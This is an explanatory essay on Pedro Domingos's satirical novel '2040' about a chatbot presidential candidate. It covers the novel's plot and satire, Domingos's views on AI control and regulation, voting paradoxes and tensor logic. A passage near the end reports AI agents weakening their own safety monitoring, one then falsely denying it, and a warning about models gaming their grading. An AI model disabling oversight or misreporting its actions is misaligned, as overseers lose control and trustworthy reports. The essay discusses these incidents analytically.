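# Pedro Domingos's novel "2040: A Silicon Valley Satire" and its picture of AI and AI safety

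## What is "2040", who wrote it, and what happens in it?

*2040: A Silicon Valley Satire* is a short comic novel by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who has spent his career on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. It came out in August 2024, during a US presidential campaign, and is about the campaign of 2040. The Republican candidate is PresiBot, a chatbot that runs in a data center and speaks through a robot body. The Democrat is a white man who passes himself off as a Lakota chief and wants to abolish the United States. Most of the book follows the two founders of KumbAI, the struggling startup that built PresiBot, as they try to keep their candidate presentable and their company in business.

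### The author and the book

Domingos, who comes from Lisbon, earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 1997, joined the University of Washington two years later and is now professor emeritus there. Researchers know him for Markov logic networks, which combine probabilistic reasoning with first-order logic, according to the show notes of the London Futurists podcast interview *ChatGPT runs for president, with Pedro Domingos*. In ordinary logic a single exception makes a general rule false, but these networks give each rule a weight, so that exceptions are unlikely rather than impossible. He reached a wider public with *The Master Algorithm* (2015), an introduction to machine learning that sorts the field's researchers into five "tribes" and argues that human-level AI will need a unification of their methods. BookBaby's *2040*, the publisher's page for the novel, puts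 the earlier book's sales at more than a third of a million copies. Domingos is also combative on X. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, an old acquaintance, writes in his blog post *Book Review* that Domingos has become notorious in the field as "a right-wing bomb-thrower".

The novel was a much smaller publishing venture than *The Master Algorithm*. BookBaby is a self-publishing service, and Fresh Fiction's *2040* (2024), a catalog entry, lists the publisher as "Author Self-Published". The novel came out on 20 August 2024. Kirkus Reviews (2024) lists 226 pages and BookBaby 228, but Reedsy's *2040*, a listing on a site for independent authors, gives a length of 40,000 words, about half that of an ordinary novel. Domingos still planned a proper launch. The marketing plan on NetGalley's *2040* (2024), a page that offered advance copies to reviewers, included a five-city tour and a Twitter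 account for PresiBot's campaign.

Domingos, a professor who had already written a successful popular science book, gave the science writer Brian Clegg two reasons for turning to farce. The interview appeared in September 2024 as Pop Science Books' *Pedro Domingos*. He thinks everyone needs to understand AI, not as an expert does but well enough to decide what they want from it, and years of talking to readers of his non-fiction had convinced him that a story communicates this best. He also could not resist, because so much in the technology world, from the hype and fear around AI to the politics, struck him as "so ripe for satire". He describes the writing as some of the greatest fun he has ever had.

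### The argument over AI in 2023 and 2024

The hype and fear he had in mind dated mostly from November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The model learns to guess which fragment of text comes next, and it writes by making that guess over and over. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material to suit it to a particular job. PresiBot's opponent dismisses it on stage as "just a large language model, fine-tuned on presidential debates". (The novel also gives PresiBot an invented technology, intelligence propagation, which Domingos told Clegg hints at his own research.)

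BookBaby's blurb describes PresiBot as "buggy and hallucination-prone". Researchers use "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. This happens because models learn to produce likely text, which is sometimes false. Lawyers and journalists were discovering the problem in their own work in 2023.

A larger worry than unreliable chatbots was that AI systems could cause serious harm, including harm from systems that people cannot control. AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent such harm. Part of the field concentrates on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The concern is roughly that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly, and might then prevent them from correcting it. Much of the money for this work has come from effective altruism,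 a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members make AI a top priority because, if the worry is sound, all future generations are at stake.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. No pause followed, but legislators had begun to act. The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, less than three weeks before the novel's release. California's legislature passed a safety bill for the largest models at the end of August, and the governor vetoed it in September.

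Domingos opposed a pause from the start, arguing against one on the London Futurists podcast in April 2023. By 2024 the hosts were calling him a "trenchant critic" both of exaggerated claims about today's AI and of calls to constrain it. The title of his Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *AI should NOT be regulated at all!*, strongly suggests that he opposes any regulation of AI.

### The first debate

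The novel opens in October 2040 at Puerto Rico State University, where Emilia Hernández of Wolf News is moderating a presidential debate. Chief John Raging Bull, the Democrat, arrives in a feathered headdress with an AK-47 and a troupe of armed warriors. He boasts of a DNA test that makes him 1/1024 Lakota. Clegg's review of the novel, Pop Science Books' *2040 (SF)* (2024), identifies him as a used-car salesman. Two years earlier, he led fifty men in pickup trucks from South Dakota to Washington in what he calls an uprising. PresiBot maintains that the scenes of destruction were deepfakes and that Raging Bull ran for president because the stunt went viral. He wants to repeal the Constitution and put the continent under a Federation of Indigenous Nations that he would lead.

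PresiBot, whose running mate is a backup copy of itself, offers to "Optimize America!" It tells Hernández that its code has a single objective, to maximize the expected utility of all Americans. When she asks for that in layman's terms, it says its makers programmed it to make Americans happy.

Ethan Burnswagger, KumbAI's chief executive, sits in the front row clutching a panic button that lets him override PresiBot and speak in its voice. The button is an app on a stripped-down phone, made by his best friend Arvind Subramanian, the company's chief technology officer. Ethan and his team have scripted answers for the predictable questions, including what happens if PresiBot gets the nuclear codes and decides to exterminate humanity, but the unpredictable ones go wrong. When PresiBot says that Americans must adapt to a hotter climate, Hernández asks whether it means lighter clothes. PresiBot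 thinks she is asking about reflecting sunlight and replies that this would not significantly cool the planet. A few exchanges later it agrees that people could go naked, and Ethan hits the button and whispers "Just kidding". Later, while a woman across the aisle distracts him, PresiBot proposes to abolish taxes and fund the government by auctioning Senate seats. Emma Zong, KumbAI's chief data officer and Arvind's girlfriend, knows where the idea came from, but someone in the audience shushes her before she can explain.

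Ethan still thinks it went well. Then a burly man shakes PresiBot's hand too hard and pulls the robot off the stage. Its neck hits a chair, and the head rolls down the aisle in front of eighty million viewers.

### How a chatbot won a nomination

After the accident, according to Kirkus Reviews, the two founders plan their next move and recall how they got into this position. They believed they had "solved" AI, but they had no customers. According to a reader on NetGalley, a court ruling had just given robots legal personhood when Ethan, over drinks, had the idea of entering their program for president to attract clients. In the novel's history, as given in the opening chapter, *United Pets v. California* made non-human beings citizens, and *Blinky v. United States* then recognized intelligent machines as non-human beings. PresiBot also explains the business plan during the debate, saying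 that its success would lead companies to buy AI chief executives from KumbAI. The robot body was an afterthought that the campaign manager insisted on, and KumbAI had to hire another firm to make it.

The joke got out of hand when PresiBot won the Republican primary. PresiBot attributes the win to being the only moderate in a field of populists. Hernández, the debate's moderator, credits the tycoon Jack Ungall, whose political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections) backed PresiBot. Raging Bull adds that this backing amounted to billions of dollars. PresiBot admits that the committee helped but denies that KumbAI ever took money from Ungall, while Raging Bull insists that the company is a shell for him. Sources outside the novel leave it unclear who is right, since Aaronson, Clegg and Kirkus Reviews all describe the plot without mentioning Ungall.

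### The campaign falls apart

PresiBot sinks in the polls, and larger companies take an interest in KumbAI. The largest is Happinet, which dominates the novel's technology industry and uses technology to control people's emotions. Aaronson reads it as a parody of Google, Meta or both. Its chief executive, Dave Newald, offers the founders $350 million for KumbAI. Kirkus Reviews places this meeting in Washington, though a NetGalley reader puts Newald's office on the 300th floor of Happinet's flower-shaped tower in San Francisco. Meanwhile, Arvind pitches the technology to another investor, Mike Granite. Raging Bull plans strategy with his campaign manager, Naomi Jackson, a Yale-trained lawyer who would rather help run an Indigenous Federation than see Republicans run the United States. The book critic Nick Rees Gardner (2024), in *Book Review*, also describes a rooftop dinner at which the trillionaires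 who run the world come to blows over their carbon footprints.

Reviews give conflicting accounts of the takeover. The Reading Cafe's *2040*, a book blog review, reports that KumbAI sells itself to Happinet once the founders can no longer control their candidate, and that the sale leads to further chaos. One NetGalley reader describes the founders as fighting off a buyout bid, which doesn't necessarily mean they succeed. Kirkus Reviews reports only the offer. A sale would help explain why Ethan loses his job at a company he founded, but Aaronson, who reports the dismissal, gives a different cause.

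The cause is an offhand remark by Ethan, who is white, about how little diversity there is in his field. In Gardner's account, the remark leads to his arrest. In Aaronson's, the public cancels him for racial insensitivity and his own company fires him. Both accounts then have him go out into San Francisco, and the book's tone changes. Fences and checkpoints divide the city into sectors by race, and a reader on Goodreads' *2040* (2024) notes that private guards have replaced the police. Ethan enters the "Black Sector" and escapes from the guards. He may also be looking for the panic button, which The Reading Cafe says goes missing in the uproar of a debate. Another NetGalley reader says the whole journey starts from "a lost gadget". Homeless people who live underground and dress as robots enter the story, and the stakes become, in Gardner's words, "life-or-death". By now Ethan, Arvind and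 Emma have formed a love triangle, which also hurts the company.

Aaronson considers these chapters the emotional core of the novel. Ethan has spent the campaign among investors and consultants, but here he meets working-class and homeless people coping with what AI has done to the economy. They give him the idea that saves the campaign, which is to have Americans tell PresiBot continuously, as they watch, what would make them happy, rather than have it work that out for itself. Domingos calls the rebuilt candidate PresiBot 2.0.

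### The election

Clegg writes that the new version arrives "after a disaster" but doesn't name it. Kirkus Reviews describes a second debate as the climax, after which, one character says, "the real roller coaster ride begins". It is unclear from either review whether the rebuilt PresiBot or the old one takes part in that debate.

The story ends on election night, when PresiBot wins. Replying to a commenter who had asked about Congress, Aaronson says the Democrats end up in control there, so PresiBot has "a difficult job ahead as the novel ends". He also wonders how a president that takes continuous direction from the public could sit through a classified intelligence briefing, a question Domingos doesn't answer. One Goodreads reader says the resolution takes about five pages, and several others took the ending for a cliffhanger and expected a sequel.

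## What does the novel mock in Silicon Valley, and does it mock AI safety and effective altruism?

Most of the jokes about technology in *2040* mock the people who sell it. In his review for Pop Science Books, Clegg picks out startups and giant technology companies with "worryingly powerful (and potentially deranged) leaders". Domingos also mocks some fears of AI but builds the plot on others, as the opening debate shows.

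### A product its makers don't trust

Ethan knows that PresiBot is broken. The opening chapter, which Reedsy carries in full, follows the debate mostly through his worries. He has the panic button because PresiBot is prone to saying stupid things. To save money, only its face and hands have synthetic skin, which nobody outside KumbAI knows. Its hydraulics still jerk. When one of Raging Bull's warriors throws a tomahawk and misses, PresiBot tells the audience that a tomahawk couldn't get through its casing anyway. "Technically not true," thinks Ethan, who then wonders whether PresiBot knows what it's saying.

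KumbAI publicly claims to have solved AI. When Hernández doubts that a dozen people could have done so, PresiBot answers "I'm the proof." BookBaby calls the candidacy "a desperate publicity ploy", and PresiBot itself makes the sales pitch on live television. It says an AI chief executive would have superhuman intelligence, cost far less than a human one and rid boards of "overpaid, egocentric" bosses. Ethan, himself a chief executive, assumes that women smile at him because he looks like James Dean. He cringes when PresiBot adds that it's only fair for KumbAI to make some money out of its election.

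The slogan "Optimize America!" mocks the engineer's belief that politics is a calculation nobody has done properly yet. PresiBot says there is nothing wrong with the country "that can't be solved by logic and massive computation". An optimizing program needs an objective function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. PresiBot's formula is the expected utility of all Americans, or how well off each outcome would leave them, weighted by how likely that outcome is. It claims voters can trust it because they can inspect its code. Hernández asks whether the code isn't just "quadrillions of machine-learned parameters", the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the system does. PresiBot replies that it meant the objective function.

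This is a good technical joke, because a voter could read the one line that sets the goal of making people happy and still have almost no idea what PresiBot would do in office. Hernández asks which Americans PresiBot means, and what happens when making some of them happy harms others. PresiBot says that everyone counts equally and that the rest depends on the case. When she calls this evasive, it offers her "millions of pages of specific policies".

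### Happinet, television and Ungall's money

Happinet is also in the happiness business. One reader on NetGalley describes it as a social media platform that feeds people whatever news its data miners expect to please them most. Another reports that its head, Dave Newald, invented a "neurosniffer" to read people's emotional states, that the floors of its tower are named after the seven deadly sins, and that the company motto is "Happinet Listens". Kirkus Reviews quotes Newald as saying, "Emotions are just numbers. They can be measured and tweaked like anything else." Unlike PresiBot's makers, who only hope to optimize America, Happinet already has an audience to try it on. A reader on Goodreads suspects that the company's methods may do no better than a coin flip. If so, Domingos is mocking its boasts as well as its power.

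Raging Bull owes his career to this platform. During the debate, PresiBot reminds him that he is no longer on his Happinet channel, where he can make things up "and watch the follower count go up". Television benefits from him too. When his warriors storm the stage, Hernández calls for security "with well-rehearsed panic". Soon afterwards she smiles at a meter on her desk showing that the disturbance has raised the national audience by 22 percent.

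The novel also mocks the role of tycoon Jack Ungall's money in politics. Raging Bull calls PresiBot "a silicon stooge" for Ungall's business interests. PresiBot replies, as a human candidate would, that Ungall's political action committee can't legally coordinate with its campaign. Later it proposes auctioning Senate seats because "we need to be honest about how money rules politics". Ethan treats this as a malfunction, but it is the frankest thing either candidate says about money all evening. Emma Zong, who manages KumbAI's data, recognizes the idea, so PresiBot probably picked it up from something a person wrote.

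### How the debate treats the danger of AI

The panic button is a large red circle on a phone screen. Below it flash the words "DON'T PANIC", which also appear on the cover of the guidebook in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The button can't turn PresiBot off, and even as an override it is not a very good safeguard. Ethan's thumb brushes the screen during a question about the Statue of Liberty, which is lying face down in the water, and PresiBot's voice glitches mid-word. When he uses the button on purpose, to pass off the remark about going naked as a joke, nothing comes out at first because he whispers too softly.

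He also has to keep it secret. When Naomi Jackson, who runs Raging Bull's campaign, looks across the aisle, he holds the phone to his ear as if he were taking a call. He thinks she would love to get hold of it, or even to know that it exists, because whoever has the phone can speak as the Republican nominee for president.

So Raging Bull, the buffoon of the scene, is right about an important point, that people control PresiBot. Before PresiBot speaks, he tells "those who control you" to press the "Play" button. PresiBot later assures Hernández that KumbAI controls it no more than her parents control her, even though Ethan is sitting in the front row with the override in his hand.

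The law requires every robot to have an R on its forehead. American robots also can't have human names, and Hernández addresses the candidate as "Mn.", apparently short for "Machine". Rules like these help people recognize when they are dealing with a machine, which is also the aim of some of the disclosure rules in the European Union's AI Act, but they don't reveal who controls it. The R is misleading when PresiBot says "Just kidding", because the words are Ethan's.

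The novel makes the same joke with the court rulings that let PresiBot run, which extended to machines the standing already given to pets. Hernández objects that citizenship for animals was only symbolic, since they can't vote or hold office. PresiBot points out that a donkey ran in that year's Democratic primary. She answers that the donkey's owner was the real candidate, then corrects "owner" to "caregiver". PresiBot says it doesn't have that problem because it is cleverer than any previous president, although it also has a caregiver, who has his thumb on the button.

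The characters make little progress on whether PresiBot is sentient, meaning able to feel anything. Raging Bull says PresiBot isn't sentient, and PresiBot says Raging Bull isn't Lakota, but both are trying to score points and neither offers an argument. "AIs have been sentient for decades!" PresiBot insists. A minute later, accused of serving Ungall, it calls itself "just a computer program", and when Hernández asks about corporate ownership, it says it is "a legally recognized artificial person". Domingos lets it claim whichever status suits the question, and he doesn't say which is true.

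Hernández raises the fear closest to the concerns of AI safety when she asks what would happen if PresiBot got the nuclear codes and decided "to exterminate humanity to make way for robot-kind". Ethan's only reaction is that they knew this question was coming. PresiBot says it resents the question, complains of "carbonism" and declares that "Silicon lives matter". It adds that an AI already runs the Federal Reserve and that no AI has ever tried to exterminate anyone. A safety researcher would find this a poor argument, since an AI's clean record with limited powers is weak evidence of how it would behave with control of nuclear weapons. In the novel it works well enough as a debating reply. Domingos mocks both the question and the answer, which borrows the language of anti-discrimination campaigns to avoid a question about weapons.

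PresiBot argues that the nuclear codes belong with "a highly optimized decision system", not an erratic human. The plot supports this argument when, shortly afterwards, Raging Bull promises to threaten Canada, Mexico and Brazil with nuclear attack. Raging Bull also warns of a "robot takeover". When PresiBot tells him to make up his mind whether it is a stooge of Ungall's or part of the great robot conspiracy, he says both. In this scene, the characters who voice fear of a machine uprising are a television host asking a stock question and Raging Bull, a fraud with an AK-47.

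The novel treats other fears about AI more favorably. Raging Bull says that a brain in a data center is "just asking to be hacked", and PresiBot replies only that it knows nothing about data center security. Hernández asks why Americans should accept a president that a company owns and how they can be sure it has no bugs, and PresiBot admits that it has them. Everything that goes wrong on stage comes from PresiBot's misunderstanding of ordinary speech or from the people around it, and a handshake finishes off the robot. PresiBot does boast that it would simply move to another body if someone destroyed this one, which would alarm a safety researcher. Hernández takes the boast as an explanation for its choice of running mate.

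### The later chapters and the kill switch

No reviewer describes PresiBot resisting its makers or pursuing a goal of its own. In The Reading Cafe's account the founders lose control of PresiBot, and Kirkus Reviews praises Domingos for "illustrating the dangers of advanced AI", but the internal threats Kirkus lists are the technology's limitations and flaws and the quarrels within the team. The people chasing Ethan when he runs for his life in San Francisco are human guards. One Goodreads reader mentions a "final catastrophe" near the end without explaining its cause, so the later chapters may be less reassuring about AI.

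Aaronson mentions a smaller joke that fits the pattern, in which the characters wonder whether trucks will still have human drivers just so there is someone to blame after a crash. Ethan has a similar job in the front row, though he would prefer to keep it secret.

Domingos discussed the novel on Eye on A.I. (2024), the journalist Craig S. Smith's podcast, in an episode with nearly eight minutes on "AI Governance and the Kill Switch Debate". A kill switch shuts an AI system down, and California's vetoed safety bill would have required developers of the largest models to have one. Safety researchers worry that a sufficiently capable system might stop people from using the switch. Ethan's button doesn't raise that worry, because PresiBot doesn't know or care that it is there. His troubles with it are a sweaty thumb, a low voice and the risk that a rival will steal it. The episode's summary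 fits this reading, since it describes the novel as raising questions about control and the flaws of "both AI systems and human decision-makers", and it distinguishes Domingos's view of the dangers from "apocalyptic fears of superintelligence".

The broadcaster Andrew Keen calls the book a warning about "the technological limits of AI" in the introduction to his Keen On America interview with Domingos. Domingos told Clegg that language models will remain unreliable, and he put an unreliable one on the novel's debate stage.

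### Is there a joke about effective altruism?

There is no documented evidence that the novel mocks AI safety or effective altruism. The opening chapter has no effective altruists, AI safety researchers or organizations resembling either. Dozens of readers have described the novel on NetGalley and Goodreads, often listing its targets, and neither they nor the professional reviewers mention effective altruism. Aaronson's silence is stronger evidence than most, because he had just spent about two years working on AI safety at OpenAI and would probably have noticed a caricature of his colleagues. All of them could have missed a passing joke in a later chapter, but they are unlikely to have missed a major target.

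The interviews add no evidence that the novel mocks AI safety or effective altruism. According to the notes to the Machine Learning Street Talk episode, Domingos criticizes the approaches of OpenAI and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. London Futurists lists the 2023 pause letter among its follow-up links, but that connects the letter to the conversation, not to the book. Domingos's hostility to AI regulation isn't evidence that the novel mocks either movement.

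PresiBot's objective, to maximize expected utility while counting everyone equally, is the nearest thing to a hint of effective altruism. It is close to how many effective altruists reason, and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, also appears on the London Futurists list. But textbooks have long defined a rational AI agent as one that maximizes expected utility, so a computer scientist writing about an AI candidate would use the phrase anyway.

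The publisher promises satire of "the fear and hype surrounding AI", a broader target than any one movement, and the novel satirizes the hype more than the fear. One NetGalley reader mentions a chapter titled "The Singularity Is Here", which seems to play on *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's optimistic book about machines overtaking human intelligence. Another chapter title, "Only We Can Save The Planet", seems to mock rich philanthropists and may be connected to the trillionaires' rooftop dinner that Gardner describes.

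### The satire of progressive politics

Domingos mocks the progressive left more openly. Raging Bull, whose slogan is "Make America Go Away", plans to turn the suburbs into "white reservations", and he accuses PresiBot of "denying my lived experience" when it calls his uprising a hoax. President Amanda McGrath let his convoy reach Washington on the grounds that stopping it would have been racist. His running mate, Joe Blur, is an average white man whose job is to reassure other average white men. A NetGalley reader says a Department of Imaginary Injustices appears later in the book. Aaronson credits Domingos with "some very solid satirical digs at wokeism", and a Goodreads reader who enjoyed the novel lists cancel culture and diversity programs among its targets.

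The debate mocks the right less. Wolf News stirs up its conservative viewers for ratings, and PresiBot says its Republican rivals were "all busy attacking each other", but none of those rivals appears on stage.

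## Which of Domingos's own views does the novel carry, and how do they stand up?

In *Diella e Grok, os "chatbots" que chegaram ao topo da política* (Torrao, 2026), an article for the Portuguese weekly *Weekend*, Domingos calls the novel a battle for control of PresiBot. He deliberately made the candidate a non-character. The characters who matter, he says, are its creators and the people trying to control it. The plot supports this description, since Happinet tries to buy KumbAI, Raging Bull insists that Ungall already owns it, and Ethan has to guard the phone with the override.

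### Who controls the machine

Domingos holds the same view outside fiction. The notes to *AI, Control, and the path to Dystopia* (2025), an Escaped Sapiens podcast episode that uses the novel as its starting point, summarize his view that AI is a human-made tool that won't take over the planet like the Terminator, but that people will use it to shift the balance of power among themselves. *Against pausing AI research, with Pedro Domingos* (2023), a London Futurists episode released three weeks after the pause letter, covered a related argument, that the danger is AI's incompetence, not its growing competence. PresiBot illustrates this well, since it does its damage by misunderstanding people. If incompetence is the problem, a pause makes little sense, because it would leave everyone with the incompetent systems for longer.

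The title of his August 2024 Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *AI should NOT be regulated at all!*, is blunter than the episode's notes, which mention skepticism about "current AI regulation efforts" and a case for developing AI faster. Part of that case is competition. When Torrao asked about the US plan to run Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on the Pentagon's networks, Domingos said the risks included errors and security holes, but that it would be suicidal for the Pentagon to ignore a technology that may decide future wars.

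His view of responsibility requires some law, though. He told Torrao that AI systems belong to people or organizations, and that the owner is responsible for what the system does. A court would have to enforce that, so "not at all" probably means no rules aimed specifically at AI. He also thinks everyone must understand enough about AI to demand and take control of the decisions it makes about them. This happens easily in the novel, because PresiBot's own creator decides that the public should have that control. A company like Happinet, whose business depends on steering its users, would have little reason to give it to them, and voters who wanted to force it to would need legislation.

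Safety researchers have a different objection, that Domingos leaves out the AI itself as a contender for control. The characters in *2040* fight over who will control PresiBot, and all of them assume that somebody will. But developers train a modern AI system by reinforcing whatever behavior scores well, rather than writing in a goal line by line, and the system may end up pursuing something that only resembles what the score was supposed to measure. The London Futurists conversation about this problem included examples on both sides. Humans turned wolves into dogs, which pose no threat to us. Yet evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and many of them use contraception. The dog example is less reassuring than it seems, because breeders could judge a dog by watching it and were always cleverer than the dog.

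This worry has become more pressing since the novel came out. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The fear is that models are learning to game the grading. A month earlier OpenAI had described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

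Domingos could fairly call that incompetence, since the agents misread what they were told. The incident was far from a takeover, and Christiano's forecast is one expert's judgment. But OpenAI owned those agents and wanted the monitoring left alone, so a system's owner doesn't necessarily control it. Domingos's argument also requires separating incompetence from loss of control, and the incident makes that harder, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions and competently carries out the misunderstanding shows both.

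### PresiBot 2.0 as a proposal

The novel resolves the fight with PresiBot 2.0. Ethan realizes, as Domingos told Torrao, that it would be best for the people to share control of the president. As Aaronson describes it, citizens watch PresiBot and register, second by second, what they think it should say or do. PresiBot makes a decision that incorporates their responses. Viewers then react to what it has said or done, and the cycle repeats.

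The change deals with an old problem in AI safety, that a goal can sound attractive and still be dangerous. London Futurists lists it as the "King Midas problem", after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. The original PresiBot had to work out what would make Americans happy, whereas viewers can tell the new one when it has got them wrong. But the new one is still open to the problem that worries Christiano, because a clever machine can raise its second-by-second approval score either by serving viewers or by changing their minds, which Happinet already does as a business.

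Domingos means the idea seriously. Democracy runs on 18th-century technology, he told Clegg in the Pop Science Books interview. A few hundred representatives with limited minds and conflicts of interest make the big decisions, and they hear from voters only every few years. "Your model is your representative," he said, "and it has all the time for politics that you don't." Keen On America has him promising that something like this, "an agora in a Presibot", could be close to reality by 2040. (The agora was the public square of an ancient Greek city.)

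Domingos conflates two designs here. In the novel, as Aaronson describes it, one machine listens to everyone who is watching. But people with two jobs watch less than retired people do, so the audience doesn't represent the electorate. Giving each voter a personal model would solve this, because the model would stand in for them all day. By January 2026 Domingos had moved toward personal models. He told Torrao that AI agents could represent citizens, talk continuously with the agents of people with similar interests, form alliances and deal with government at every level. He expects a return to something like classical direct democracy.

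Both designs need a rule for turning many opinions into one decision, and Aaronson's description gives none beyond PresiBot's "vast AI powers". More computing power may not help. Suppose that three voters tell PresiBot how to spend a budget surplus, and that they rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tax cut | Sea wall | Job training |
| Ben | Sea wall | Job training | Tax cut |
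| Cal | Job training | Tax cut | Sea wall |

Ana and Cal prefer the tax cut to the sea wall, Ana and Ben prefer the sea wall to job training, and Ben and Cal prefer job training to the tax cut. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each voter's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A president that obeyed the majority second by second would keep switching from the tax cut to job training, then to the sea wall, then back to the tax cut, because a majority would always prefer the next option.

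PresiBot could stop after two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, but the order would decide the result. Job training wins if the first vote is between the tax cut and the sea wall, while the tax cut wins if the first vote is between the sea wall and job training. Whoever sets the order chooses the policy, and in the novel that would be KumbAI or whoever ends up owning it. So the fight over control continues inside the software, where viewers can't see it.

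The same circle can arise when agents negotiate. Ana's agent and Cal's might agree on the tax cut, but Ben's agent can then break up that agreement by offering Cal's a deal on job training, which both Ben and Cal prefer. PresiBot could instead ask how strongly people feel and add up the answers, which is close to its original objective of maximizing expected utility. This usually produces a winner, but it requires a common scale for comparing Ana's feelings with Ben's, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates. In real electorates, one option beats all the others on many questions, but sometimes there is no single "popular will" for a machine to find.

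Where there is an answer, it may be a bad one. Seth Finkelstein, commenting under Aaronson's review, asks what the American popular will was on slavery or on the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Constitutions protect minorities partly by slowing majorities down, and PresiBot 2.0 would speed them up. (The Democrats who win Congress at the end of the book might slow it down again.)

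Aaronson's question about classified briefings is hard to answer. If PresiBot shares the briefings with its viewers, their contents are no longer secret. If it doesn't, it must either follow its viewers' uninformed opinion or decide alone, as the old version did. Personal models could in principle receive the briefings and vote without revealing the contents to their owners, but the owners would then have no way to check whether the models had represented them well.

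Another reader of Aaronson's blog calls the plot "Interface, in reverse". *Interface* (1994) is a thriller by Neal Stephenson and George Jewsbury, first published under the name Stephen Bury. Its candidate is a human governor who has a chip in his brain after a stroke. His secret backers use the chip to feed him the live reactions of a small panel of voters, and he adjusts his speeches as he gives them. The technology is much the same as PresiBot 2.0's, but in *2040* live feedback takes control of the candidate away from a few rich people instead of giving it to them. The difference lies in who runs the connection between the public and the candidate, so it matters a lot that Domingos leaves that part vague.

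In September 2025, after the novel came out, the Albanian government named a chatbot, Diella, as its minister for public procurement. Many people took the appointment for a publicity stunt, as the candidacy of KumbAI's PresiBot was in the novel. The government says that humans supervise Diella and that elected politicians make the final decisions. Domingos told Torrao that ministers and chief executives might one day all be AI, but that this is unlikely, in some respects a bad idea, and "highly premature" in the short term. He prefers the example of investment funds whose AI "partners" vote on acquisitions but don't make the final decision.

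So Domingos isn't recommending that anyone elect a chatbot soon, and he describes the novel's scenario as fiction, though also as a warning. The sociologist Vania Baldi, whom Torrao interviewed alongside him, agrees that such systems could make politics more open if citizens can inspect the data and the algorithms and trace how a system got from input to output. Domingos adds that nobody today should believe anything an AI tells them and that people must verify all of it. That condition is harder to reconcile with his own proposal, because the appeal of a model that represents you is that it can take part in politics when you don't have time. A citizen who checked everything the model said and agreed to would lose the time it was meant to save.

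### The bet against language models

The proposal therefore depends on AI becoming much more trustworthy, and Domingos doesn't expect that from language models. In September 2024 he told Clegg that the world finally had the data and computing power for human-level AI but not the learning algorithms. He said language models wouldn't reach human level because "reliability and generalizability will continue to elude them". Generalizability means coping with situations unlike those in the training data.

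PresiBot runs on an invented alternative, intelligence propagation. BookBaby quotes Publishers Weekly's praise for the novel's "explorations of intelligence propagation", but the quoted line doesn't explain the term. The name recalls backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Domingos told Clegg that the research behind intelligence propagation combines neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs reason with explicit rules, but that the novel's version is "just a teaser".

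The research is very probably tensor logic, a programming language that also aims to unify neural networks and symbolic AI. He didn't name it to Clegg, but he was already explaining it on Machine Learning Street Talk five days after the novel appeared.

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, set out the language in full. It rests on the observation that a logical rule and a basic neural-network calculation are the same operation on different kinds of numbers. One of his examples is a rule about families:

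Aunt(x, z) ← Sister(x, y), Parent(y, z)

In words, x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some person y, and y is a parent of z. Now put the facts into tables of ones and zeros. The entry S<sub>xy</sub> is 1 if x is y's sister and 0 if not, and P<sub>yz</sub> does the same for parents. The rule becomes an equation:

A<sub>xz</sub> = H( Σ<sub>y</sub> S<sub>xy</sub> P<sub>yz</sub> )

To find out whether Rosa is Tom's aunt, the program goes through every possible y and multiplies the two entries. If Rosa is Jim's sister and Jim is Tom's father, Jim contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Everyone else contributes 0. Σ adds these up, and H, a step function, turns any positive total into 1 and leaves 0 as 0. H is needed because some rules can succeed by more than one route. For example, if someone is your ancestor on both sides of the family, the sum is 2. A simple artificial neuron also multiplies pairs of numbers,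 adds the products and passes the total through a function like H, but its numbers can take any value and some of them are learned from data.

Neural networks represent each object by an embedding, a list of numbers, and training gives similar objects similar lists. A tensor logic program can use that similarity to reason by analogy, applying conclusions about one breed of dog to a similar breed it has little information on. A setting called temperature controls how freely it does this. The promise of reliability depends on setting the temperature to zero, where Domingos writes that only exact matches count and the program draws only conclusions that follow from its facts and rules. (The function he prints for this would count any positive similarity as a match at zero temperature, so a working version needs a stricter cutoff.) Language models also have a temperature setting, but at zero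 they just pick the most likely next fragment of text every time, whether or not the result is true.

Domingos qualifies this claim. On Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2025, a host objected that good deduction from a bad model of the world would also be hallucination. Domingos agreed. He guarantees only that conclusions follow from premises, so wrong premises will lead to wrong conclusions. He also said that the cure for hallucination was "subject to empirical verification". Flawless deduction wouldn't have prevented PresiBot's stage mishap with the lighter clothes, because its answer was reasonable for the question it thought it had heard.

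Domingos's paper reports no experiments. Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, ran three. In the first, they took 1,727 parent-child links from the Bible and applied an ancestor rule as a matrix multiplication, repeating it until it produced no new ancestor relationships. This took 74 rounds and gave 33,945 relationships. In the second, they trained a small network on which city is the capital of which country and which country is in which region. The network could then chain the two relations to place capitals in their regions, although its training data contained no such links.

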